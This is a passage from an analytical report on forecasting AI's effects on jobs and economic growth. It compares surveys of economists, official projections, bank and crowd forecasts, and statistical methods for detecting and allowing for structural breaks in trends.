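The bottom rows of the table show why breadth matters so much. With very fast AI, raising AI's share of the work from 50% to 90% multiplies output by about five, but raising it from 99% to 100% multiplies output by eleven. A worker who does the last 1% is essential until AI can do that too. So the historical pattern could hold for years while AI takes over one task after another, and then fail when few tasks are left.

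### AI that speeds up research

The most radical argument is that AI could greatly speed up economic growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. In ordinary growth models, new ideas come from researchers, and population limits the number of researchers. If AI could do research, a richer and more advanced economy could run more AI, and the resulting ideas would advance the economy further.

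Whether that loop speeds up depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Suppose the amount of AI research doubles every time technology doubles. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last one, it will take three quarters as long. If it needs three times as much, it will take half as long again. Starting from a first doubling that takes ten years, the times in years are:

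| Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 times | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 50.6 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 years. That can't happen, so growth would accelerate until something else limited it, such as energy, materials or the time that experiments take.

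Evidence on the effort needed is mixed. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled more than twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more effort than the one before, well within the range where the loop would speed up. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in growth. Each doubling of productivity in the economy seems to have needed several times as much effort as the last, so the loop would slow down.

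Bottlenecks apply to research too. If AI did 90% of research work a thousand times as fast and people did the rest at their current speed, research would go about ten times as fast. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), treats three paths for AI up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

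American economic growth, however, has been very steady. In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016), Charles Jones calculated that income per head had grown by about 2% a year since 1870, at about 1.8% up to 1929 and 2.2% from then until 2007. Electricity, the car, the computer and the internet all arrived in that time, and none moved the long-run rate far from 2%. Even the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s affected only one part of the economy.

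A forecaster should take this record seriously, but it's weaker evidence than its length suggests. Each new technology may have begun to drive growth just as the previous one's effect was fading, in which case AI may be what keeps growth at 2%. The record also begins in 1870, and income per head hardly grew for most of human history, so a forecast from the longer record would have to allow for at least one large acceleration. AI might also be able to do research itself, which none of the technologies since 1870 could do.

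Steady growth is also weak evidence that work will change little. Farming shrank to a small fraction of American employment while income per head grew at close to its usual rate. A forecast that growth will stay near 2% is therefore compatible with almost any forecast about particular jobs.

### How cautious forecasters did on AI progress

A 2022 tournament directly tested how well continuity works as a guide to what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it for 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in various risks, and included questions about how well AI would do on several tests by mid-2025. The institute scored the answers in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table gives the average probability each group had put on the results AI actually achieved.

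| What AI achieved | Superforecasters (%) | AI specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2 | 25.0 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| A gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

Both groups expected far too little progress, and the superforecasters, who rely most on base rates, expected the least. The four questions are closely related, so this is closer to one large miss than four separate ones. It is still serious, because the progress came from a trend that was already visible, and the forecasters expected that trend to slow down.

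The same forecasters expected too much progress in some climate technologies, including cheap green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general. One likely difference is that those technologies need factories, pipelines and investors, while an AI laboratory can improve a test score without waiting for anybody else.

In 2025 the institute set up a panel of AI experts, with superforecasters for comparison, which it surveys regularly. The two groups mostly agree, but where they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. Many of the panel's questions run to 2030 or later, so it will take time to learn whether the forecasters have corrected the earlier mistake.

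On the Remote Labor Index, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong within about a year. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) collected real freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as design, video and data analysis. They gave AI agents the client's instructions and files, and human judges decided whether the result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, which means the success rate had doubled about every three months.

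A jump of 39 points in 13 months can be consistent with the gradual improvement that Mertens and colleagues found, because gradual improvement on the steps of a project can produce sudden improvement on the whole project. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step succeeds 83% of the time, the whole project succeeds 2.4% of the time. If each step succeeds 96% of the time, the project succeeds 44% of the time.

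*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports much less impressive results from that same month, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% when Epoch's staff graded the work by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, even though the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings.

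The two tests measure different kinds of work. A freelance project comes with a written brief, and the judges compare one finished product with another. An employee also has to know what the organisation cares about and which result is worth reporting, and little of that is in the files. The index also leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team, both of which take up much of an ordinary job.

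The rise in the index could change whether using AI saves a firm time. Suppose a project takes a person 30 hours, the AI's attempt costs almost nothing, and checking it takes three hours. If the attempt fails, a person does the project from the beginning. At a 2.5% success rate, the average project takes 32 hours, longer than without AI. At 41.3%, it takes about 21 hours, nearly a third less. The firm breaks even at a success rate of 10%. So a sensible firm would have refused to use AI for this work in October 2025 and adopted it a year later. A person would still need to check the work, since Epoch found that models preferred their own work to better work by humans.

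### Capability and use

The arguments about breadth and faster research are mainly about what AI can do. The case for a break from the historical pattern is strong there, because forecasters who expected continuity have a poor record and the Remote Labor Index rose more in 13 months than a cautious forecaster would have allowed for in several years. The claim that faster research will lead to explosive growth is far more speculative, because it depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much of the work people still have to do.

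The speed of AI's uptake and the small amount of rebuilding it requires both concern how people use it, and there the evidence for a break from the historical pattern is mixed. People took up AI at work about as fast as they did the PC at first, and faster since. But each person saves about as much time as in 2024, and firms have changed little. Expecting the status quo has therefore worked much better for forecasting how established organisations work than for forecasting what AI can do.

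Use of AI doesn't rise smoothly as the technology improves. In the freelance example, improving the AI from 2.5% to 9% would have changed nothing the firm did, but improving it from 9% to 20% would have led the firm to use it. Years of little change in use are therefore weakest as evidence about the future where the AI is almost worth the time it takes to check its work. A better model makes much less difference for work that depends on trust, legal responsibility or other people's agreement.

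## How much change do published forecasts expect?

Most people who publish forecasts about AI and work expect AI to improve a great deal and the economy to change slowly. Forecasters can assume continuity in what AI can do, in how quickly firms adopt it, or in what then happens to jobs and growth. Readers usually can't tell from a single headline number which of these a forecaster has assumed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people about AI's progress and its economic effects separately, which makes it unusually easy to distinguish their assumptions about each.

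### What economists expect

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They forecast US statistics for 2030 and 2050, both without any conditions and under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

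- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

AI counted as having an ability only if it could match people on cost and reliability. The researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and practical problems could delay the use of AI's abilities.

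The table gives the economists' answers. The probabilities are averages, and the other figures are medians.

| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Rapid, 10th to 90th percentile | No conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (%) | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 | | |
| Growth in GDP, 2025–29 (% a year) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Growth in GDP, 2045–49 (% a year) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 | 2.5 |
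| Labour force participation, 2030 (%) | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 54.7 to 62.3 | 61.0 |
| Labour force participation, 2050 (%) | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 45.5 to 61.0 | 58.3 |

The economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance, but they expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.4% over the five years to 2025. Even under rapid progress, their median forecast for the late 2040s was below the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast came near explosive growth of 30% a year.

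A forecast close to the trend can still include change. The participation rate was 62.6% in January 2025 and has been falling for about two decades. The economists applied a status quo prior to that trend, so they expected the rate to keep falling, to a level the country last saw in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs.

The groups gave similar answers about 2050, except on growth under rapid progress. In the next table, "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

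| Group | Probability of rapid progress (%) | Growth if rapid (% a year) | Participation, no conditions (%) | Participation if rapid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0 | 3.5 | 58.3 | 55.0 |
| AI experts | 16.1 | 5.3 | 59.7 | 54.0 |
| Superforecasters | 12.6 | 4.0 | 58.2 | 54.6 |
| General public | 18.1 | 4.5 | 60.0 | 58.0 |

The superforecasters gave rapid progress the lowest probability, as they had given the lowest odds to AI's test results in the 2022 tournament.

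The economists also expected the mix of jobs to keep shifting in its usual direction. Without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, they forecast that white-collar work would grow from 20.4% of the labour force in 2025 to 22% in 2050. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected that share to stay at about 20% and the blue-collar share to fall from 13% to 8%. Researchers usually find that office work is the most exposed to AI, but the economists' predictions about which occupations would grow by 2030 were unrelated to a standard exposure score.

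These are the views of a small and unusual group. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to under-represented groups. They couldn't adjust for the traits that make someone willing to spend a working day on a survey.

### Why the economists stayed near the trend

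Respondents had to explain their forecasts in writing. When economists gave reasons why better AI would add only modestly to growth, they most often wrote that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. Others expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to cancel some of the gains. Some pointed to limited supplies of energy and chips, and to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

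On labor force participation, many expected AI to replace workers at first and new occupations to absorb them later. A few thought AI might make people rich enough to choose leisure over work, while others worried that workers would stop looking for jobs because their skills had become worthless. The participation rate could be the same in either case, but people's lives would be very different.

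One economist explicitly predicted a return to normal growth. The economist expected AI to raise total factor productivity growth to about 1.8% a year, as information technology did in the late 1990s, and growth to fall back to its historical average when the boom faded. The level of productivity would still be higher than it would have been without the boom.

The argument that AI will spread slowly is stronger for 2030 than for 2050. Productivity in American factories surged about 36 years after the first electric motor. If AI takes as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the surge would begin around 2058, and growth in the late 2040s could still look ordinary. The personal computer took about 15 years from its 1981 launch to the boom of the late 1990s. On that schedule, AI's boom would start around 2037 and could be over by 2050. A forecaster who relies on these precedents should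 therefore expect a surge at some point, but it may come before or after the five years the survey asked about.

Population ageing is a much firmer reason to expect participation to fall, because everyone who will be over 65 in 2050 is already alive.

Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's design may also explain some of the agreement on the trend. The survey displayed each statistic's history prominently beside the question, which may have drawn people's answers towards that history.

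### Rebuilding the forecast from its parts

A mixture forecast is an average of the forecasts made under several scenarios, weighted by the probability of each. The economists' figures for participation in 2050 give

0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 = 57.6%

Their stated forecast without conditions was 58.3%, so the parts roughly reproduce the whole. For growth the match is closer, at 2.6% against 2.5%.

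The remaining gap of 0.7 points arises partly because medians don't combine the way averages do. Suppose three economists each give even odds to a calm scenario and a disruptive one. The first expects participation of 60% in the calm scenario and 40% in the disruptive one, the second expects 60% and 58%, and the third expects 58% and 57%. Their overall forecasts are 50%, 59% and 57.5%, so the median is 57.5%. Averaging the two scenario medians, 60% and 57%, gives 58.5%. In the actual forecasts, using the economists' median probabilities instead of the averages doesn't close the gap, since it gives about 57.7%.

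Now suppose the economists have badly underestimated AI's progress, and the right weights are 15% for slow, 35% for moderate and 50% for rapid:

0.15 × 59.2 + 0.35 × 57.0 + 0.50 × 55.0 = 56.3%

More than tripling the chance of rapid progress lowers the forecast by only 1.3 points. Someone certain of rapid progress would still forecast 55%.

The assumed size of the break makes a bigger difference. The table varies participation under rapid progress and leaves the other two scenarios alone.

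| Participation in 2050 if progress is rapid | Mixture, rapid at 14% | Mixture, rapid at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 61.0% (economists' 90th percentile) | 58.4 | 59.3 |
| 55.0% (their median) | 57.6 | 56.3 |
| 45.5% (their 10th percentile) | 56.2 | 51.6 |
| 30.0% | 54.1 | 43.8 |

Some experts have made forecasts like the one in the bottom row. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to its regular panel in February 2026, a quarter of the 51 computer scientists on it expected participation of 30% or lower in 2050 if progress was rapid.

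At a 14% chance of rapid progress, moving from the economists' median to their 10th percentile lowers the mixture about as much as raising the probability to 50% does. The probability matters a great deal only when the break is large. In the bottom row, raising the probability from 14% to 50% lowers the forecast by ten points.

The February panel also gives a rough check on whether real forecasters who consider rapid progress more likely expect lower participation. Its 54 economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice that of the economists in the main survey, but their forecast of participation in 2050 was 60.0%, slightly higher than the main survey's. The comparison is loose because the two groups were different people.

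### Disagreement about effects

Karger and colleagues measured how much each kind of uncertainty matters with a variance decomposition. Imagine picking an economist at random, then a scenario according to the probabilities, and then an outcome from the range that this economist gave for that scenario. Repeating this many times gives a spread of outcomes, and the researchers split the spread into four sources. For participation in 2050 they are:

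| Source of the spread | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| An economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 56.7 |
| Different economists expecting different outcomes in the same scenario | 39.7 |
| An economist expecting different outcomes in different scenarios | 3.5 |
| Disagreement between economists over the scenarios themselves | 0.2 |

(To do this, the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios, and dropped about 8% of the economists because their answers didn't fit together.)

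The whole spread has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, compared with about 1.3 points from differences between scenarios alone. This agrees with the mixture, in which moving between scenarios shifts participation by only two to four points.

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite about the people they surveyed. Three quarters of the economists in their survey gave rapid progress a chance of 20% or less. Their result is weaker evidence about the gap between the people surveyed and outside forecasters who think superhuman AI is a year or two away.

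The scenarios also don't clearly separate AI's capabilities from its effects. Each one combines office skills with robotics, so two people who both imagine rapid progress may imagine different machines. In their written answers, respondents who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. The researchers concluded that these differences explain little of the disagreement.

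The 2050 forecasts have a further problem because the scenarios stop in 2030. An economist who expects moderate progress by 2030 and AI that outperforms everybody by 2040 would record that belief as a large economic effect in the moderate scenario. Some disagreement over effects in 2050 is probably disagreement over what AI will do between 2030 and 2050.

### Official projections

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic projections for the US Congress, expects labor force participation to average 62.1% from 2046 to 2050, almost exactly today's rate. The economists' slow scenario is 2.9 percentage points lower. That gap has little to do with AI, yet it is more than two thirds as large as the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios.

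Subtracting the 4.2 points that separate the economists' slow and rapid scenarios from the CBO's baseline gives a labour force participation rate of 57.9% for 2050. The economists' unconditional forecast was 58.3%, though they gave rapid progress only a 14% chance. Much of the apparent reduction from AI in a forecast can therefore come from the choice of baseline. One point of participation is about 2.76 million people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey. On today's population, the economists' forecast implies roughly 10 million fewer people in the labour force than the CBO's.

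The CBO's flat forecast still assumes some change, because the overall rate can stay level in an ageing population only if people of a given age become more likely to work. The CBO also expects total factor productivity to grow by 0.8% a year from 2025 to 2029 and 1.1% in the late 2040s, close to the recent rate of about 1%. The economists expected 1.2% and 1.5%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 3% over the next decade. This growth is slow mainly because the population is ageing, and the projection doesn't appear to allow for large job losses. Such projections can miss a break in a trend even when forecasters know its causes, as happened when the Bureau projected that the number of bank tellers would hold steady in the 2010s.

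### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect AI to displace more workers, but they tie the timing to the state of the economy. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports their November 2026 outlook, which forecasts one more year of low hiring and few layoffs before displacement rises, with 2.4% growth in 2027 and no recession. A month earlier, Goldman's Joseph Briggs had estimated that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs to AI during the transition. He found that automation does limited damage while the economy is healthy and speeds up in downturns, as it has for routine jobs since the 1980s.

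A 9% job loss would be easier to notice if much of it came at once. With about 160 million people on payrolls, 9% is 14.4 million. Spread evenly over ten years, that would add 120,000 layoffs a month to the present 1.6 million, a 7.5% increase that economists might struggle to spot. If half of the loss fell in an 18-month downturn, it would add 400,000 a month, or 25%.

Goldman's forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on its forecast that there will be no recession. Even if the bank is right about next year, the reprieve may be short. If the chance of a recession is 15% each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 56%.

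Lichtenberg also cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation by 2035. The midpoint, about 7% of employees, is similar to the rate of occupational churn per decade from 1940 to 1970, although churn counts only net shifts.

### The crowd at Metaculus

Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts of American employment from the public and from five professionals who have to explain their reasoning. In early December 2026, the median forecasts were for total employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035.

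The 2027 forecast is close to the status quo. One of the professionals described it as resting on a "mostly normal economy", and another started from the employment trend and went slightly below it. The crowd's forecast for 2035 is about 7 points below the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection, a difference of around 11 million jobs.

The professionals gave several reasons for the delay. One expected new firms built around AI to need several years to displace the old ones, and cited photographic film processing as a precedent. Digital cameras had made the job nearly obsolete, yet employment in it took from 2010 to 2015 to halve, a loss of about 13% a year. Another thought that jobs with one step only a person can do would survive until 2030, but that AI would have improved enough by 2035 to remove this protection.

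The crowd's forecast for 2030 is closer to the economists' than it looks. The economists' medians for labor force participation (61.0%) and unemployment (5.0%) imply that about 58% of adults would have a job in 2030, down from 60% in January 2025. If the adult population grows by 0.5% a year, employment would fall by about 1%, compared with 0.5% in the crowd's forecast. The crowd's forecast seems more alarming because it is stated as a loss of jobs, while the economists' is stated as rates near their trend.

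The two groups differ more about which jobs will be lost. Metaculus forecasters expect large job losses by 2035 among lawyers, software developers and financial specialists. They expect only a mild decline for teachers, whose AI exposure is high, because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low exposure scores, but forecasters expect robots to start replacing them by 2035.

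The questions don't mention AI, so a recession or a fall in immigration could also produce the predicted losses. Metaculus has asked forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving, which should show how much of the decline they attribute to AI. Metaculus has not yet published a comparison. The site's good record comes mostly from questions with much shorter deadlines.

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) combines the two views. He is fairly confident that AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment and equally confident that it will cause painful changes in particular jobs. He expects these changes to take years and probably decades in total, though a single occupation could change quickly. For example, suppose 20 occupations each employ 1% of workers, a new one starts to shrink every two years, and each loses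 half its jobs in three years. Jobs in an affected occupation, such as typing or translation, would fall by about 21% a year, while the country as a whole would lose about 0.25% of its jobs a year before counting any new ones.

### Telling language models to expect reversion

Some forecasters now ask language models for job forecasts, and the prompt can tell the model to expect a return to the status quo. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4o-mini, on job postings from the recruitment site Indeed. They gave the models each sector's figures from 2020 to 2023 and asked them to predict 2024 and 2025. They also assigned the models seven roles, and the prompt for an "industry researcher" included the instruction "Revert toward equilibrium after shocks."

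The table gives the average squared error (lower is better) for three of the roles and for a simple rule that predicts the mean of the last three figures.

| Method | Yearly postings | Quarterly postings |
|---|---|---|
| Industry researcher, told to expect reversion | 1,272 | 1,991 |
| Human resources manager | 951 | 1,579 |
| General economic analyst | 1,280 | 1,335 |
| Mean of the last three figures, no language model | 1,525 | 526 |

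The instruction to expect reversion did reasonably well but was never the best. The test can't isolate its effect, because the prompts also differed in what else they told the model to consider. For example, the human resources manager's prompt told the model to limit implausible jumps from year to year.

"Equilibrium" is also ambiguous. Postings rose steeply in 2021 and 2022 and then fell, so a model could have taken it to mean the level before the pandemic, the average since, or the old trend. The choice matters, as the results for the simple rule show. That rule, which expects each series to stay near its recent level, beat every role on quarterly figures but did worse than all three roles in the table on yearly figures, probably because the three-year mean included the hiring boom. All three models are now old, so the results are little evidence of what current models could do.

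### Forecasters who expect very capable AI soon

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progresses rapidly, with a 90th percentile of 9.9%. The low end of Amodei's range is about the same as the economists' 90th percentile, even in the survey's fastest scenario for AI progress.

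The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes the boldest forecast of capability. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

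The researcher Ege Erdil expects a similar outcome to the AI Futures Project, but later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a 20% chance that an explosion of AI progress would produce better-than-expert AI before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil still expects far more change than the economists, who forecast that 58% of adults will be working or looking for work in 2050.

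The table shows where each forecaster relies on continuity.

| Forecaster | Where continuity enters | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | Economic effect | The level of participation |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Economic effect | Slow growth in employment |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | Diffusion and economic effect | The trends in growth and participation |
| Goldman Sachs | Diffusion | Few layoffs, until the next downturn |
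| Metaculus | Diffusion | A nearly normal labour market in 2027 |
| Berger | Economic effect | Total employment, though not particular jobs |
| Erdil | Capability | Gradual progress, probably for another decade or more |
| AI Futures Project | Not in capability | |

Forecasters in different rows can agree more than they seem to. The AI Futures Project's range of 35% to 65% has a midpoint of 50%, which is also the weight on rapid progress in the second mixture. A forecaster could accept that weight, keep the economists' view of what rapid progress would do, and forecast participation of 56.3% in 2050.

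Combining them this way may understate the change. The survey's rapid scenario describes AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, and the AI Futures Project describes stronger AI that arrives earlier. Economists who forecast 55% participation in the survey's scenario might forecast less in the stronger one. If participation there were 30%, as some of the computer scientists expected, the same 50% chance would give a forecast of about 44%.

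## How can reversion and a break be combined in one forecast?

A mixture forecast needs a probability for each scenario, and the probability of a structural break is usually the hardest to estimate. A forecaster can estimate it in stages: decide exactly what to forecast, check whether the trend has already changed, allow for a break that starts later, and adjust for what has happened since the technology arrived.

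### Choosing what to forecast

Lee (2026), in *Position*, argues that anyone predicting AI's effect on work has to specify the outcome, the time horizon and the level of aggregation (a task, a firm, an occupation or a country). A forecaster also has to decide whether "no change" means a constant level, trend or growth rate.

Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and has been growing by 1% a year. The forecast of its employment in ten years is 100,000 if continuity means the present level, and about 110,500 if it means the present growth rate.

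Here, a break means that employment starts shrinking by 3.3% a year, the average rate at which bank teller employment has fallen since 2010. If that started today, the occupation would have about 71,500 workers in ten years. The remaining step is to decide how to weight 71,500 against 110,500.

### Testing whether a trend has changed

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, studied whether shocks to an economy fade. In some series, which statisticians say have a unit root, every shock permanently changes the level, so there is no trend to return to. In others, shocks wear off and the series returns to its trend.

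Standard tests can't reliably distinguish a series that returns to its trend from one in which shocks last if the trend itself has changed once. Perron therefore allowed for one change in each trend, a drop in level at the crash of 1929 in a set of long historical series and a flatter slope after 1973 in postwar output. With that change allowed, most of the series returned to their trends, and the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock were the only shocks that lasted.

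This model is useful for forecasting changes in work because in it ordinary disturbances fade, but the trend shifts once every few decades.

Perron took the two dates from historical events. An analyst who instead picks a date because the graph seems to bend there will find too many breaks, so economists have also developed tests for breaks whose dates are not known in advance. Hansen (2001) reviews these tests in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* and applies them to American manufacturing productivity.

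The basic method is to try every possible date for the break. Suppose growth over six years was 2.1%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 3.1%, 2.9% and 3.0%. With one average for all six years (2.5%), the squared misses add up to 1.54. With separate averages for years 1–2 and years 3–6, they add up to 0.79, and with a split after year 3, only 0.04, so the best candidate is a break after year 3. Splitting a series almost always reduces the misses, though, so the analyst then has to check that the reduction is bigger than the best split of an unbroken series would produce by luck.

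The number of possible combinations of break dates grows quickly with the number of breaks. There are about 4.4 million ways to place three breaks in 300 quarters of data. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an algorithm that finds the best dates with a number of calculations that grows only with the square of the length of the series, or roughly 90,000 here.

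### How much of the past to use

If the trend has changed, the obvious response is to throw away everything from before the change. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this is often a mistake. Old data pull the estimate towards a growth rate that no longer applies, but a short run of new data gives a noisy estimate. For a simple average, the trade-off is

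expected squared error = (size of break × share of data from before it)² + noise² ÷ number of quarters used

The table assumes that quarterly growth, expressed as a yearly rate, varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Lower values in the table are better.

| Data used | 1-point break, 2 years ago | 2-point break, 2 years ago | 1-point break, 6 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
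| Only quarters since the break | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Also the 10 quarters before it | 0.81 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| Also the 40 quarters before it | 0.88 | 2.97 | 0.53 |

After a small, recent break, a forecaster does better by including ten years of data from before the break, even if they know when it happened. After a large break, including the older data makes the forecast worse. Pesaran and Timmermann also found that old data help less if they were noisier than the new data. This is a reason to give data from 2020 and 2021 less weight when forecasting work, since the lockdowns made almost every series swing wildly.

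In practice nobody knows the date or the size of a recent break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest making several forecasts, each using a different length of past data, and averaging them so that the result doesn't depend on one badly chosen window. For the invented occupation, that could mean averaging forecasts based on its growth over the past three, ten and twenty years.

### Why a break takes years to confirm

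With the same noise, the average of *n* quarters has a standard error of 3 ÷ √*n* points. It therefore takes about 12 quarters, or three years, to separate a growth rate of 3.0% from one of 1.3% by two standard errors. If the rates are only one point apart, it takes nine years.

Those two rates come from the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), which uses a model to assign each quarter since 1947 a probability of belonging to a period of high or low productivity growth. Growth averages 3.0% a year in the high periods and 1.3% in the low ones. In hindsight, the shifts date to 1973, 1997 and 2005. With only the data available at the time, the model would have needed about two years to detect each of the last two.

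It does this partly by using extra data. In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003) proposed adding consumption and pay to the productivity figures, because all three should follow the same trend in the long run and their short-term noise partly cancels out.

The model has also given false alarms, mostly around turning points such as the recession of 2007 to 2009. Data revisions can change its estimates too. In August 2024 it still indicated low growth. The government then revised its figures going back to 2018, which raised productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 points a year, and the model's estimated probability of high growth was then 41%.

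A similar model gave equally inconclusive results a year later. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimated a 57% probability of a high-growth period at the end of 2025 based on output per hour, but 21% based on total factor productivity. The gap probably reflects heavy investment in AI equipment, which raises output per hour without necessarily making the economy more efficient overall.

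The economists then reran the model with data ending in 1997, when the computer boom had already begun. It gave rising but inconclusive probabilities, with output per hour again ahead of total factor productivity. A forecaster would expect an unclear reading like this both early in a boom and during a temporary upswing, which is why the economists offered only "cautious optimism".

The latest yearly growth in output per hour, 2.1%, doesn't settle it either, because it is almost exactly halfway between the Cleveland model's two rates.

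### Allowing for a break that hasn't started

Even a forecaster who is sure the trend is intact today has to consider whether it will stay intact. In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004) developed a forecasting method that allows for future breaks. They tested it on the interest rate on three-month US government debt, in which they found six breaks between 1947 and 1997.

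The forecast for each future month combines two predictions. One assumes that the latest pattern continues. The other assumes that a break has replaced it with a new pattern, drawn from the range of patterns seen after past breaks. The first prediction gets less weight the further ahead the month is.

The forecasts started in December 1997 and covered the next five years. In late 2000 the pattern seems to have broken again, and interest rates fell sharply. The typical error of the combined forecast was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a conventional forecast fitted to the whole history. In 2001 and 2002 the actual rate was in the extreme tails of the no-break forecast two thirds of the time, but never in the extreme tails of the combined forecast.

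The test covers only one series and one starting date, and a method that allows for breaks was bound to do well in a period that contained a break. The method also assumes that future breaks will resemble past ones, which may not hold for AI. Still, it lets a forecaster allow for a break without predicting when it will come.

The Cleveland model's three shifts in 77 years work out to about a 4% chance of a break each year, and the six breaks in interest rates work out to about 12%. The next table shows how yearly chances like these build up over time.

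| Chance of a break each year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 3% | 3% | 14% | 26% | 53% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 72% |

If the chance of a break is 3% a year, the status quo is very likely to last five years and has about an even chance of lasting twenty-five. Each figure is 1 minus the chance of getting through the whole period without a break, so the middle row over five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14%.

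As the forecast horizon lengthens, the expected effect of a break grows faster than the probability of one, because the losses from an early break have more time to accumulate. If a break permanently lowers an occupation's annual growth by one percentage point and has a 3% chance of happening each year, the average shortfall is about 0.4% after five years and nearly 8% after twenty-five, which is about eighteen times as large.

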